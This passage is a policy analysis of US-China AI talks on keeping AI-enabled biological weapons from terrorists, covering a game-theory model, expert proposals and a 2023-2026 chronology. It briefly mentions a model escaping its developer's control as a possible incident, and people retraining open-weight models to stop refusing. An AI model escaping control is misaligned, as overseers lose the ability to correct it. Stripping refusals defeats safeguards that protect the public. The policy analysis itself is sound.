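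Beijing may also limit its best models for reasons unrelated to terrorism. In July 2026 its Commerce Ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing overseas access, and in October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. If China holds back its best models anyway, it gives up less by signing an agreement with the United States. But the October draft would do little to restrict the models a terrorist could download. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft simplifies licences for open-source exports and exempts technology that is already public. The misuse concern the ministry cited was malicious software, which suggests that biology was not its main concern.

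### An example with invented numbers

A small model from game theory shows why the cost matters so much. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose an attack would do 100 units of damage to each of two states, A and B. The chance of an attack is 10 percent if either state leaves its models unguarded, because an attacker will use the unguarded ones, and 2 percent if both guard their models. Guarding costs each state 3 units. A state's expected loss is what it spends on guarding plus the chance of an attack times 100.

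| | B guards | B does not guard |
|---|---|---|
| A guards | A pays 5, B pays 5 | A pays 13, B pays 10 |
| A does not guard | A pays 10, B pays 13 | A pays 10, B pays 10 |

If both sides guard, each loses 3 + 2 = 5, and neither wants to stop because its loss would rise to 10. If neither guards, each loses 10, and neither wants to start alone because it would lose 3 to safeguards and still face the full risk, for a total loss of 13. Both outcomes are therefore stable, but both sides are better off when both guard. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each side mainly needs assurance that the other will guard too.

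The game also gives a rough idea of how much assurance is enough. If A thinks that B will guard with probability *p*, A's expected loss is 13 − 8*p* if it guards and 10 if it doesn't. Guarding is therefore better when *p* is above 37.5 percent. So the two states don't need to trust each other very much, which supports the claim that they can cooperate out of self-interest.

Suppose B's loss from guarding rises to 9, as might happen to a country whose companies depend on open weights. Even if A guards, B's total loss is 9 + 2 = 11 if it guards and 10 if it doesn't, so B prefers not to. A can work this out, so it doesn't guard either, and each country loses 10. More assurance won't help, because B would refuse to guard even if it were certain that A would.

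A transfer could help. If A gives B something worth *t* on condition that B guards, A loses 5 + *t* and B loses 11 − *t*. Both lose less than 10 when *t* is between 1 and 5. At *t* = 3, each loses 8. A could also share a technique that makes guarding easier for B. Once the burden of guarding falls below 8 for B, it wants to guard whenever A does. The Permissive Action Links were roughly this kind of gift.

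In practice the two states may not agree on what one should give the other. A column in Townhall (2026) describes meetings with Communist Party advisers and the directors of Chinese AI laboratories. They all complained first about export controls, then about restrictions on remote access to computing power and on named Chinese firms, and only after that asked to talk about managing risk. Beijing might well accept limits on open weights in exchange for more chips. But many American officials value the lead in chips far more than a somewhat lower risk of terrorism, so they could easily refuse that exchange.

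The model assumes each state can see whether the other is guarding, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company really removed dangerous data from an AI model. It also leaves out third states. If a developer elsewhere released an unguarded AI model, guarding by A and B might lower the chance of an attack only from 10 percent to 8. Each would then have an expected loss of 3 + 8 = 11, compared with 10 if neither guarded, so neither would guard even at the original cost. The same could happen if safeguards work less well than people hope. Since nobody knows the real chance of an attack, or how much AI adds to it, two honest governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether guarding is worth it.

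The two states in the model also care only about their own costs. Rivals often care about who is ahead, and such a state might refuse a deal that saved it 2 if it saved the other side 4. Neither state in the model worries that the other is making biological weapons itself.

### How rivalry over AI could change what states believe about each other

Nathan Paxton, a senior director for biological policy at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, thinks the last of these worries could grow. Biological weapons are cheap and potentially devastating but slow and unpredictable, so he argues that whether a state wants them depends on its larger aims, such as security, prestige or the survival of the regime. Its intentions can therefore change when its strategic situation does. Outsiders have trouble seeing the change because the same equipment has both civilian and military uses.

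When evidence is this ambiguous, leaders rely on what they already believe. Paxton takes this point from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders generally assume the worst about a rival and that suspicion in one area spreads to others. American politicians and company heads say that the United States must keep its lead in AI and lock China out. Some people in the same debate give AI a 10 to 25 percent chance of ending humanity. A Chinese leader who hears both claims might conclude that Washington wants sole control of a very dangerous technology, and might then become more suspicious of American biological research, even if that research had not changed. If China responded with more secretive research of its own, American officials would become suspicious in turn. Scholars call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to defend itself look like a threat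 to another.

This objection is serious because it means that an agenda item about terrorists can't stay separate from the rivalry between the states discussing it. For example, an American agency that tests whether a model could help a novice with a pathogen needs experts on that pathogen and may keep the results secret. American officials would call this protection against terrorists, but a suspicious Chinese official could see it as a government secretly learning how well AI helps people make biological weapons.

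Paxton presents this only as a possibility and offers no evidence that Chinese leaders have changed their minds about American biological intentions. The general mechanism he describes has better support. When Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China, the state-run *Global Times* called the plan a "Cold War playbook". The dispute over the Ukrainian laboratories, in which China voted with Russia, is almost exactly what Paxton fears, because the American programme there aimed to secure pathogens.

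The usual reply is that suspicion makes talks more necessary. That seems right if the two sides use the talks to explain in advance what they are testing and why, and less so if they only exchange warnings about terrorists. A state that already suspects its rival has little reason to believe general assurances.

### Is it the right place to start?

Even someone who accepts all four premises might prefer to begin with state programmes. States have run the largest biological weapons programmes, American intelligence agencies still worry mostly about states, and most of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases had links to a state. Guarding models against amateurs does little to stop a government, which can train its own. A defender of the item would say that the BWC already forbids state programmes and that talks on the two subjects can proceed in parallel. But the BWC has no inspectors, so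 if the great powers give their limited attention to terrorists, nobody may end up checking the powers themselves.

Washington and Beijing may prefer cooperation that does not constrain them. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the dialogue and incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 restrain neither country's AI, leave the balance between them unchanged, and include no verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, not arms control. This is fair and not necessarily a criticism, since such measures can keep a misunderstanding from escalating. But it makes an agreement to talk about non-state actors weak evidence that either power takes the threat seriously. Better evidence would be a sacrifice by one of them at home, such as adopting a rule its own companies disliked.

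Hacking is the most obvious alternative to bioterrorism as the top agenda item. Ryan Hass of Brookings, speaking with Edelman in July 2026, said that AI-assisted cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure seemed to be the most pressing issues for the two governments. Edelman had heard real concern about bioterrorism from Chinese experts, but called it "a pretty tall order" for Trump and Xi to discuss something so sensitive. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* expected little from the two leaders' September summit on any AI subject, because their countries had different priorities, politics and business models.

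However, biological weapons are easier to discuss than hacking in one respect, because both governments have formally renounced them. The two governments can talk about keeping such weapons from terrorists without either having to defend a right to use them, although each may still doubt that the other has kept its promise. Talks about criminal hackers, by contrast, soon run into questions about the governments' hacking of each other, which both intend to continue.

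## What experts have proposed that great-power talks should cover

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart government talks on AI, but they left the agenda largely open. Researchers and former officials have proposed many plans for the talks, most of which combine some of six instruments: notices of AI incidents, exchange of testing methods, safeguards for open-weight models, rules on DNA orders, warnings about suspects, and joint statements by leaders. Few of the plans are mainly about biology, so it is not obvious what each instrument would do about a terrorist who wants to start an epidemic.

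### What unofficial dialogues agreed on biology

Many of the ideas come from track two dialogues, which are non-binding talks between experts and former officials. Brookings and Tsinghua University's CISS have run one on AI and national security since October 2019. Four participants, including Kyle Chan and Qi Haotian, wrote essays on non-state actors. Each gave only a personal view, but all four support some kind of common safeguard against biological misuse.

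A second dialogue, run by the Geneva organisation INHR and the Washington think tank CNAS, came closer to an agreed text. It set up a working group on AI and biology in May 2024. INHR and CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* lists 20 measures. Fifteen organisations endorsed them, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Russians took part in the wider dialogue, but no Russian organisation endorsed the measures.

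The list covers nearly all of the instruments, which suggests that Chinese and American biosecurity experts mostly agree on what would help. Agreement was probably easier because many of the measures would only have governments "consider" or "explore" something.

### Notices of AI incidents

A notification mechanism is an agreed procedure for one state to tell another promptly about a dangerous incident. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose making one part of a standing dialogue. The two governments would first agree on what counts as an incident and regularly exchange information about risks and domestic rules. They would then set a procedure for urgent notices and meet after each incident to review it. A coordinating group would run the dialogue, with subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists.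 A biological case would also need public health officials.

The model for an AI channel is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren think such precedents show that the two countries can keep talking if meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. But Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Talks on AI could also stop when the two sides most needed them.

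In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposes starting smaller, with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies that could later grow into a crisis mechanism. In the Brookings essays, Chan proposes hotlines partly because a group might attack one country and make the attack appear to come from the other. Hotlines could matter a lot in biology, since nobody may know at first where an outbreak came from. A message from Beijing might give Washington a reason to wait for laboratory results, even though it would not prove Beijing's innocence.

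### One case, from the company to the other capital

Suppose an American company's filters flag a user who has asked for help with a contagious virus and written that he wants to hurt people. He bought access through a reseller, and his connection seems to come from a Chinese city. These obstacles also exist in real cases.

1. The company closes the account and has to decide whether this is an incident at all, since nobody has come to harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the European Union's code of practice, under which developers report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. A blocked request may not qualify. If the threshold is too low, officials will drown in reports about odd questions, and if it is too high, the notice may arrive after the outbreak.
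2. The company decides whether to tell the American government, which has no comprehensive federal rule requiring it to. Developers already exchange information on threats and dangerous capabilities through their association, but Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing Incident Reporting and Incident Response Frontier AI Risks* notes that the association has no role in mandatory reporting. Privacy could also hold things up. American law lets communications providers hand over messages in an emergency that threatens lives, but lawyers may disagree about whether a vague plan typed into a chatbot is one. The user might be a novelist.
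3. American officials decide how much China may know. If some of the man's requests got past the filters, copies of them would show others how to do the same. An intelligence agency may have identified him by a method it wants to keep secret, or may prefer to watch him for a while.
4. Officials try to work out who he is. The reseller hides its customers' locations, so he may not be in China. He may also work for a Chinese state institute, as scientists in several of Anthropic's five cases apparently did. In that event, a warning to Beijing would be an accusation, and it might tip off the very people it was about.
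5. Somebody sends the message, and somebody in Beijing with the authority to act has to read it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements did not say who would staff the planned channel or what would follow an alert. Chinese police might stop an attack, find nothing, or arrest a harmless man on thin evidence. Washington might never learn which.

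The two governments could remove some of these obstacles in advance by agreeing on a short standard notice that gives the type of threat, the likely location and the urgency but leaves out the man's messages. At an event in October 2026, Chan recommended starting with such "selective sharing", based partly on already public information, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

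A Chinese company would face different obstacles. In the report by 鲁 and colleagues, Li Qiang lists several Chinese laws that require incident reporting, and 2025 rules that sort cybersecurity incidents by severity. A Chinese developer may therefore have a clearer duty than an American developer to report a hacked server, but a suspicious conversation about a biological virus does not obviously count as a cybersecurity incident.

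The biggest gap is that none of this starts if the man runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

### Exchange of testing methods

Several experts want the two governments to compare how they test models for dangerous biological abilities. In a Carnegie Endowment article, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) proposes starting the talks with testing. Each side would explain how it organises red teams, the people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Neither side would reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive information or the specialist biological knowledge behind its tests. American officials would prepare with the developers, who know the models best and could point out what would give away trade secrets.

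*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation that found the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 less reliable than American models at refusing requests to make bioweapons. If Chinese developers learned to test refusals properly, they could fix weaknesses before release. That would help against an amateur who uses the model unmodified, but much less against someone who retrains an open-weight model to stop refusing.

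China could also contribute to the exchange. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic found the results similar to his company's. A two-way exchange would be easier to defend in both Washington and Beijing.

The dispute over what to share is about how much a technique improves safety relative to how much it improves capability. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) says he would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure safety that precisely. The ratio may also be worse in biology, given the risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe in sharing tests.

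Once both sides remove the prompts and the biology, much of what is left is already in published papers. The exchange could still help each side judge the other's officials. Sheehan argues that officials who discuss a risk in detail soon reveal whether they have thought hard about it, which is difficult to fake in front of specialists.

For biology specifically, INHR/CNAS also recommend that testers examine models together with the robots and software the models work with, and that they not make a dangerous design in a laboratory to confirm it. Where testers need an experiment, they should use a harmless substitute. Agreeing to use only harmless substitutes would make sense even for governments that share no test results, since it could ease the kind of suspicion that Nathan Paxton describes.

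### Safeguards before open-weight release

Chan argues that if the two countries' safety rules differ, malicious users will pick the least restrictive model. He calls this "safety arbitrage" and proposes common guidelines on what models may answer about biology, chemistry and hacking. Such guidelines would work reasonably well for models that companies run themselves, but for open-weight models, the decision whether to release them matters more.

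Xiao sets out a release procedure in the report by 鲁 and colleagues. Before releasing a model's weights, a company would test what the model can do, including in the hands of non-experts, and bring in outside biosecurity specialists. It could then release a model with ordinary reasoning and programming skills, but restrict one with a proven ability to help with biological weapons. It could also widen access in stages, or delay releasing the weights until safety research catches up. Cloud providers would watch for dangerous uses after release.

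An international version would need a shared threshold for "proven ability". The companies would run the tests, a national body in each country would check them, and the two bodies would tell each other at least which models had passed. INHR/CNAS suggest starting more narrowly, with limits on the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. That would affect few commercial products, so China would give up much less than under a general limit.

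Of the proposed measures, an agreement on open models would probably do the most to keep dangerous AI itself from terrorists, and would probably also be the hardest to reach. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think the two countries should work together to make open models more secure, which is an unsolved technical problem. But they warn Washington not to use the talks to press China to restrict open models, and point out that the Trump administration itself encourages them.

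One argument for a release rule is that open weights are easier to check than closed ones. American testers can download a Chinese model and see how it answers, without sending inspectors to a Chinese company. They can't rule out that someone will later get more dangerous information out of it, but they would probably notice if the developer had ignored the rule completely.

### Matching rules on synthesis screening

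Biology experts mention screening DNA orders more often than AI experts do. Michael O'Hanlon raises it in the Brookings essays, and INHR/CNAS recommend screening rules for DNA manufacturers, their customers and the makers of benchtop machines.

To match their rules, the two governments would have to agree on the shortest sequence that suppliers must check, how suppliers identify customers, and what happens after a suspicious order. Each country's standards body could then test its own suppliers' software. Neither government would need to reveal anything about its AI models, though they might have to compare their lists of dangerous sequences, parts of which could be sensitive. Suppliers would also need a way to warn each other about customers they refuse, who could otherwise order from the other country. Companies may not want to share customer data with foreign competitors, so a government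 office might have to pass on the warnings.

Screening would work against non-state actors whichever AI model they used, including an old open-weight one. That makes it at least as promising as measures that deal with AI directly. The main difficulty for American negotiators is that the November 2026 policy covers only buyers with federal funding, so they would be asking China to match a rule that the United States does not yet apply to all American buyers.

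### Warnings between police or intelligence services

In addition to incident notices for emergencies, Chan wants the United States and China to regularly share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, covering what they were doing, examples of their prompts, patterns of behaviour, and possibly their names. He notes that the two countries' agencies have worked together before on terrorism, drugs and cybercrime, "albeit to a limited degree".

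In the report by 鲁 and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of CISS goes further, proposing that governments combine communications records, money transfers and travel data so that investigators could connect pieces of a plot scattered across several countries. This could be very valuable for a biological plot, because one country might see the conversations with a chatbot and another the laboratory purchases, and neither might look alarming on its own.

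Sun also explains that this is unlikely because major powers fear that sharing intelligence and the AI models they use to analyse it would leak sensitive data. American agencies would also worry that China might use the data to pursue exiles whom it calls terrorists. A more realistic version would leave out names and describe only methods, such as how resellers disguise their customers. Companies could use this to improve their filters, but it wouldn't help the police find anyone. The FBI and China's public security ministry could share names only when both sides agree that the person is planning mass murder.

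### A joint statement on the 2024 model

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) describes "a year of grinding diplomacy" behind this agreement. In the Brookings essays, Zheng Lefeng calls the agreement largely symbolic but sees it as evidence that the rivals can agree on risks that humanity cannot accept. He wants the two countries to agree on similar "red lines" for other uses of AI and then take those red lines to other countries.

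For biology, diplomats might draft a sentence saying that neither country will let AI help anyone make biological weapons. The leaders would approve it, and both governments would publish it. No agency would have to administer it, and neither side would have to reveal secrets. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that in 2024 the two governments negotiated the timing and setting for announcing a policy that each already favoured for its own reasons, not whether to follow it.

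A statement on biology would add little to the law, because the BWC and Resolution 1540 already oblige both states to keep biological weapons from private groups. It would not deter terrorists either, but it could help inside the two governments. Chan said in October that a "green light from the top in China" matters even if a dialogue looks limited at first, and Chinese officials may need such approval before they discuss pathogens with Americans.

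### An exchange or a negotiation

Experts disagree most deeply over whether the two sides should bargain at all. MacCarthy and Schonander think they should not. In their July article for Brookings, they propose a regular exchange between technical experts about a short list of risks, including biological weapons, with neither side making promises in return for the other's. Sheehan calls his similar approach "AI safety in parallel." Each country would make its own models safer out of self-interest and learn what it can from the other. He would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

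MacCarthy and Schonander cite two experts whose ideas for talks go further, but consider both ideas too ambitious for now. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. The analyst Paul Triolo imagines a crisis mechanism with red lines on biosecurity and on use by non-state actors. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, also considers these ideas too ambitious. Asked in October whether arms control was a suitable framework, he said, "The short answer is no." He cited differing views of the risks and a lack of the data that such negotiations need.

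The modest design suits the exchange of testing methods, which both sides might want anyway, but is less suited to limits on open-weight models, which China may not accept without something in return. Sheehan replies that safety work done as a grudging concession would fail. That is probably true of research, but a company can follow a rule against releasing a particular model even if it does so reluctantly.

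Experts also disagree about which subject the talks should focus on. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes an unofficial trip to China that focused on loss of control over AI. Kelly's organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, had adapted an intelligence-agency method in which analysts agree on early warning signs in advance and then watch for them. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also puts loss of control first. It proposes an "AI red phone", a working group and a leaders' statement, all connected with slowing AI development when necessary. It mentions biological weapons mainly as one possible consequence.

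Xiao would begin with misuse by non-state actors and calls biological misuse a logical starting point, but her detailed suggestions are about cyberattacks, deepfakes and fraud. Quite often, these proposals list biology as a risk but plan in detail for something else, perhaps because many of the planners specialize in AI or cybersecurity.

In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Chinese state television set two conditions for the talks. The talks should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and the United States should show that any rules also apply to its own companies, with outside audits. Biological terrorism meets the first condition more easily than almost any other AI risk. The second condition would be awkward for the United States, which relies mostly on voluntary testing.

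### Experts or senior officials

Chinese diplomats met a team of American technical experts in Geneva in 2024. Singer writes that the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss lifting export controls, while the Americans had come to discuss something else.

MacCarthy and Schonander would have each side send both senior officials and specialists. They mention a rumour that China might choose Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership, and advise Washington to match his rank and bring specialists. Xiao sees an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities have most of the knowledge while governments make the decisions. She also wants scientists to have safe places to meet, such as third countries, because some worry that attending will cause them trouble with visas or their own authorities.

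The best mix of specialists and senior officials depends on the measure. Specialists can compare tests without a minister present, but only a senior official can order the police to act on a warning at night.

### Whether chips may come up

Singer rejects any "chips for safety" trade, in which Washington would ease its controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety measures. Sheehan would leave the talks if looser controls were all China wanted. McGuire, who favours tighter controls, also wants chip controls kept off the agenda. The official American proposal of September 2026 for an incident alert system left them out, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

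Xiao asks only that both governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. This would delay Washington's measures by only a few weeks, though critics could fairly object that China might then ask for meetings whenever it expected sanctions.

Negotiators would find it harder to leave chips out of the talks if the aim were to deny AI to terrorists altogether. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, treats this as a non-proliferation problem. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, protect model weights from theft, and make developers build in safeguards. The paper assumes that rival powers share an interest in keeping such capabilities from terrorists. But a joint system for tracking chips would require Washington and Beijing to discuss where China's chips come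 from, which most of the other experts want to avoid. The paper also expects rivals to threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking AI dominance, and that would make them reluctant to reveal where their chips are.

This conflict matters less for biology than it seems, because filters, release decisions and DNA screening don't require an inventory of chips. A plotter also needs far fewer chips to run an existing model than a company needs to train one.

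### Two parties or many

Zheng thinks cooperation between China and the United States is necessary but "far from sufficient", because malicious users can move to whichever country has the weakest rules. He would start with bilateral understandings and extend them through the UN. Qi wants companies, researchers and international organisations involved from early on, and compares this to the networks that warn countries about epidemics. He also insists that safeguards should not keep poorer countries from using AI.

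Lu Chuanying proposes the most ambitious plan (鲁 et al.), a binding convention modeled on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. It would set minimum standards for safety reviews of open-source models, with regular assessments and a fund to help countries comply. The fund is sensible because it gives poorer countries a reason to join. But ozone-depleting chemicals were easier to regulate because a limited number of factories made them, and even so, it took years to negotiate the rules and extend them to more chemicals.

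MacCarthy and Schonander propose a more cautious expansion, into a network of specialists from many governments that would have no power to regulate. They regret that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, left China out.

A notification channel seems to need only two parties, and adding more would make it harder to keep secrets. DNA screening needs many countries to take part, because a customer can order from any country that has a supplier. Singer says countries will also have to improve security at biological laboratories worldwide, though he expects the United States and China to lay the foundation.

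## What the US-China AI talks put on the agenda and produced, 2023 to 2026

Officials have so far adopted only a small part of what the experts proposed. At the seven meetings below, American and Chinese leaders or senior officials affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and promised a channel for warning each other about incidents. Neither government appears to have mentioned biological weapons in its official statements on AI from these meetings. Non-state actors came up prominently once, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the Beijing talks of May 2026, and he seems to have meant mainly hackers.

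| Meeting | Main AI item | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Risks of advanced AI | Agreement to hold government talks | 1 |
| Geneva, May 2024 | AI safety; for China, also American restrictions | One session, no joint text | 1 |
| Lima, November 2024 | AI and nuclear weapons | Matching statements on human control | 1 |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Non-state actors, in the American account only | Agreement to hold a dialogue | 1 for the dialogue, 0 for non-state actors |
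| New York, September 20, 2026 | Notification mechanism | American proposal, accepted days later | 1 |
| Washington, September 24–25, 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Nearly matching texts | 1 |
| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | "Guardrails" and human control | Separate accounts, no joint text on AI | 1 |

Level 0 means raised and dropped, level 1 a political statement and level 2 a working channel.

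### From Woodside to Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on November 15, 2023. Newspapers had reported beforehand that the two might pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, but the presidents made no such pledge. The White House said they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, and China listed an AI dialogue among the summit's outcomes.

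The two governments could easily have mentioned biology, because they had already agreed to wording on it. Two weeks earlier, both had signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI safety summit, in which 28 countries and the European Union said they were especially concerned about the risks of frontier AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. That wording was multilateral, however, and did not mention weapons or terrorists.

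The promised talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to Asia Society, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American delegation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration supported China's Foreign Ministry. None of these supporting agencies deals mainly with disease or biological weapons.

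Afterwards, each government published its own account. The Americans wrote that they had stressed safe and trustworthy AI and had raised concerns about its misuse, including by China, the only misuser they named. They did not mention terrorists. The Chinese wrote that they had objected sternly to American restrictions on their AI sector, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

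The two sides' different views of the meeting help explain why the Chinese delegation turned to export controls. In Geopolitechs' reading, China treated the AI dialogue much as it had treated climate talks, as a technical discussion that also helped to steady the whole relationship. The United States wanted a specialised channel on safety and risk. A government naturally brings up its main grievance in talks about the whole relationship, and China's in 2024 was chips. The Americans probably saw this as changing the subject.

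Biden and Xi made their statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in Lima on November 16, 2024, and both governments published it. Asia Society calls it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of 2026. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the whole Biden period "modest". The Lima understanding covers only that decision and has no inspectors or complaints procedure.

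The Geneva channel could have become a level 2 result if the officials had kept meeting, but it lapsed when the American administration changed, as did the envoy's position at the State Department. Unlike the Lima statement, the channel needed staff to continue, and Asia Society attributes its lapse mainly to how it was staffed.

### Beijing, May 2026: "non-state actors" appear

The two governments held no further formal talks on AI risks until Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Shortly before the trip, The Wall Street Journal reported that they were considering an official dialogue, with Bessent leading the American side, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai.

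In a CNBC interview during the summit, Bessent described the two sides' plan to set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes another remark, in which he said the talks were aimed at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. He counted them among the visit's three most important achievements, along with the talks on trade and investment.

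Bessent's wording is broad enough to cover a terrorist who wants a biological virus, but Lawder's report of the interview does not mention biology. The danger under discussion came from Anthropic's Mythos model, which had just exposed serious flaws in widely used software. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt markets, and the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to repair their systems.

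China published much less. On May 19, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed in answer to a question that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that he also spoke of promoting AI's development, improving its governance and serving the common welfare. He did not mention non-state actors or any other agenda item. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had advised both countries to "check brakes before setting off", which suggests an interest in safety but could refer to almost any risk.

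The silence may have been deliberate, since a Chinese official could hardly endorse the agenda as Bessent had presented it. He told CNBC he did not think the two countries would be having these discussions if China were ahead in AI, and said the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". On the same day, the Fudan scholar Cai Cuihong wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks the United States alone had defined.

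Biological risks came up around the summit in the writing of scholars and analysts. The day before Trump arrived in China, Xiao Qian of CISS named biosecurity and cybersecurity as fields where AI could increase non-state actors' power to attack. Another text from Tsinghua CISS describes the worry that small groups or individuals could gain capabilities once limited to advanced state laboratories. It concludes that "neither China nor the United States benefits from such a future", which is nearly the whole argument for putting the item on the agenda. Neither text commits the Chinese government.

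The dialogue was slow to begin. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but China did not confirm that timetable. In early September, Xiao still found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on the subject.

### New York, September 2026: from bad actors to incidents

On September 9, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. But a week later he was open to discussing "shared risks", according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). He also expected the talks to cover "both open and closed weight models".

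The reference to open-weight models could have mattered a lot for biology, but neither government mentioned open weights in the text it published in the following days. Meanwhile, China's Foreign Ministry called for "open and inclusive development" of AI and warned against "fear-mongering", in response to American companies that wanted to slow down.

Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. Afterwards, Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He compared AI to other cross-border activity and wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press story.

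The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is nearly all about trade despite its headline. Its one sentence on AI reports only that the two sides discussed it. The notification mechanism was therefore an American proposal at this point, and China had published nothing that committed it to one.

The item had also changed since May. In Beijing, Bessent had spoken about people who might misuse AI, but in New York he spoke about events, whoever caused them. This made the proposal more practical, because two governments can report an accident without agreeing on who is a terrorist, but it also made the subject vaguer. An "incident" could be a bank hack, a model that escapes its developer's control, or a plan to grow a pathogen, and a government could argue that the last is a police matter rather than an AI incident.

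### Washington, September 2026: two nearly identical texts

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25. That day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House released its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own the next day.

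ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both the American and Chinese versions. In the American version, the countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and its next session would take place "by November 2026". In the Chinese version, they "agree on the establishment" of an AI Dialogue, with the next session "in November 2026". In both, the countries agree to set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

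Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and has renamed AI "super intelligence." Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese government's English text still uses "AI." Many researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so a specialist who read only the American title might reasonably expect talks about losing control of such a system, not about a terrorist using a present-day chatbot.

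Neither passage on AI mentions biological weapons, terrorists or non-state actors. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what kinds of incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Trump had accepted the channel but said the same month that he was reluctant to add guardrails, because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list, in which AI is seventh. The sixth item is more useful for judging what the two governments can do about non-state actors. According to that item, their drug and police agencies had recently worked together on several cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and had caught dozens of suspects in the two countries.

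That is far more than they promised on AI. Drugs and AI-enabled biological threats are similar in some ways, since both involve private offenders, laboratory materials and suppliers in the other country. However, drug investigators have shipments to trace and suspects to arrest, while the evidence of a biological threat so far is mostly test results and blocked conversations with AI models. Drugs also kill many Americans every year, which gives Washington a constant reason to press for cooperation. The item on drugs shows that the two countries' police can work together despite their rivalry, but it does not show that they would do so before anyone had been hurt.

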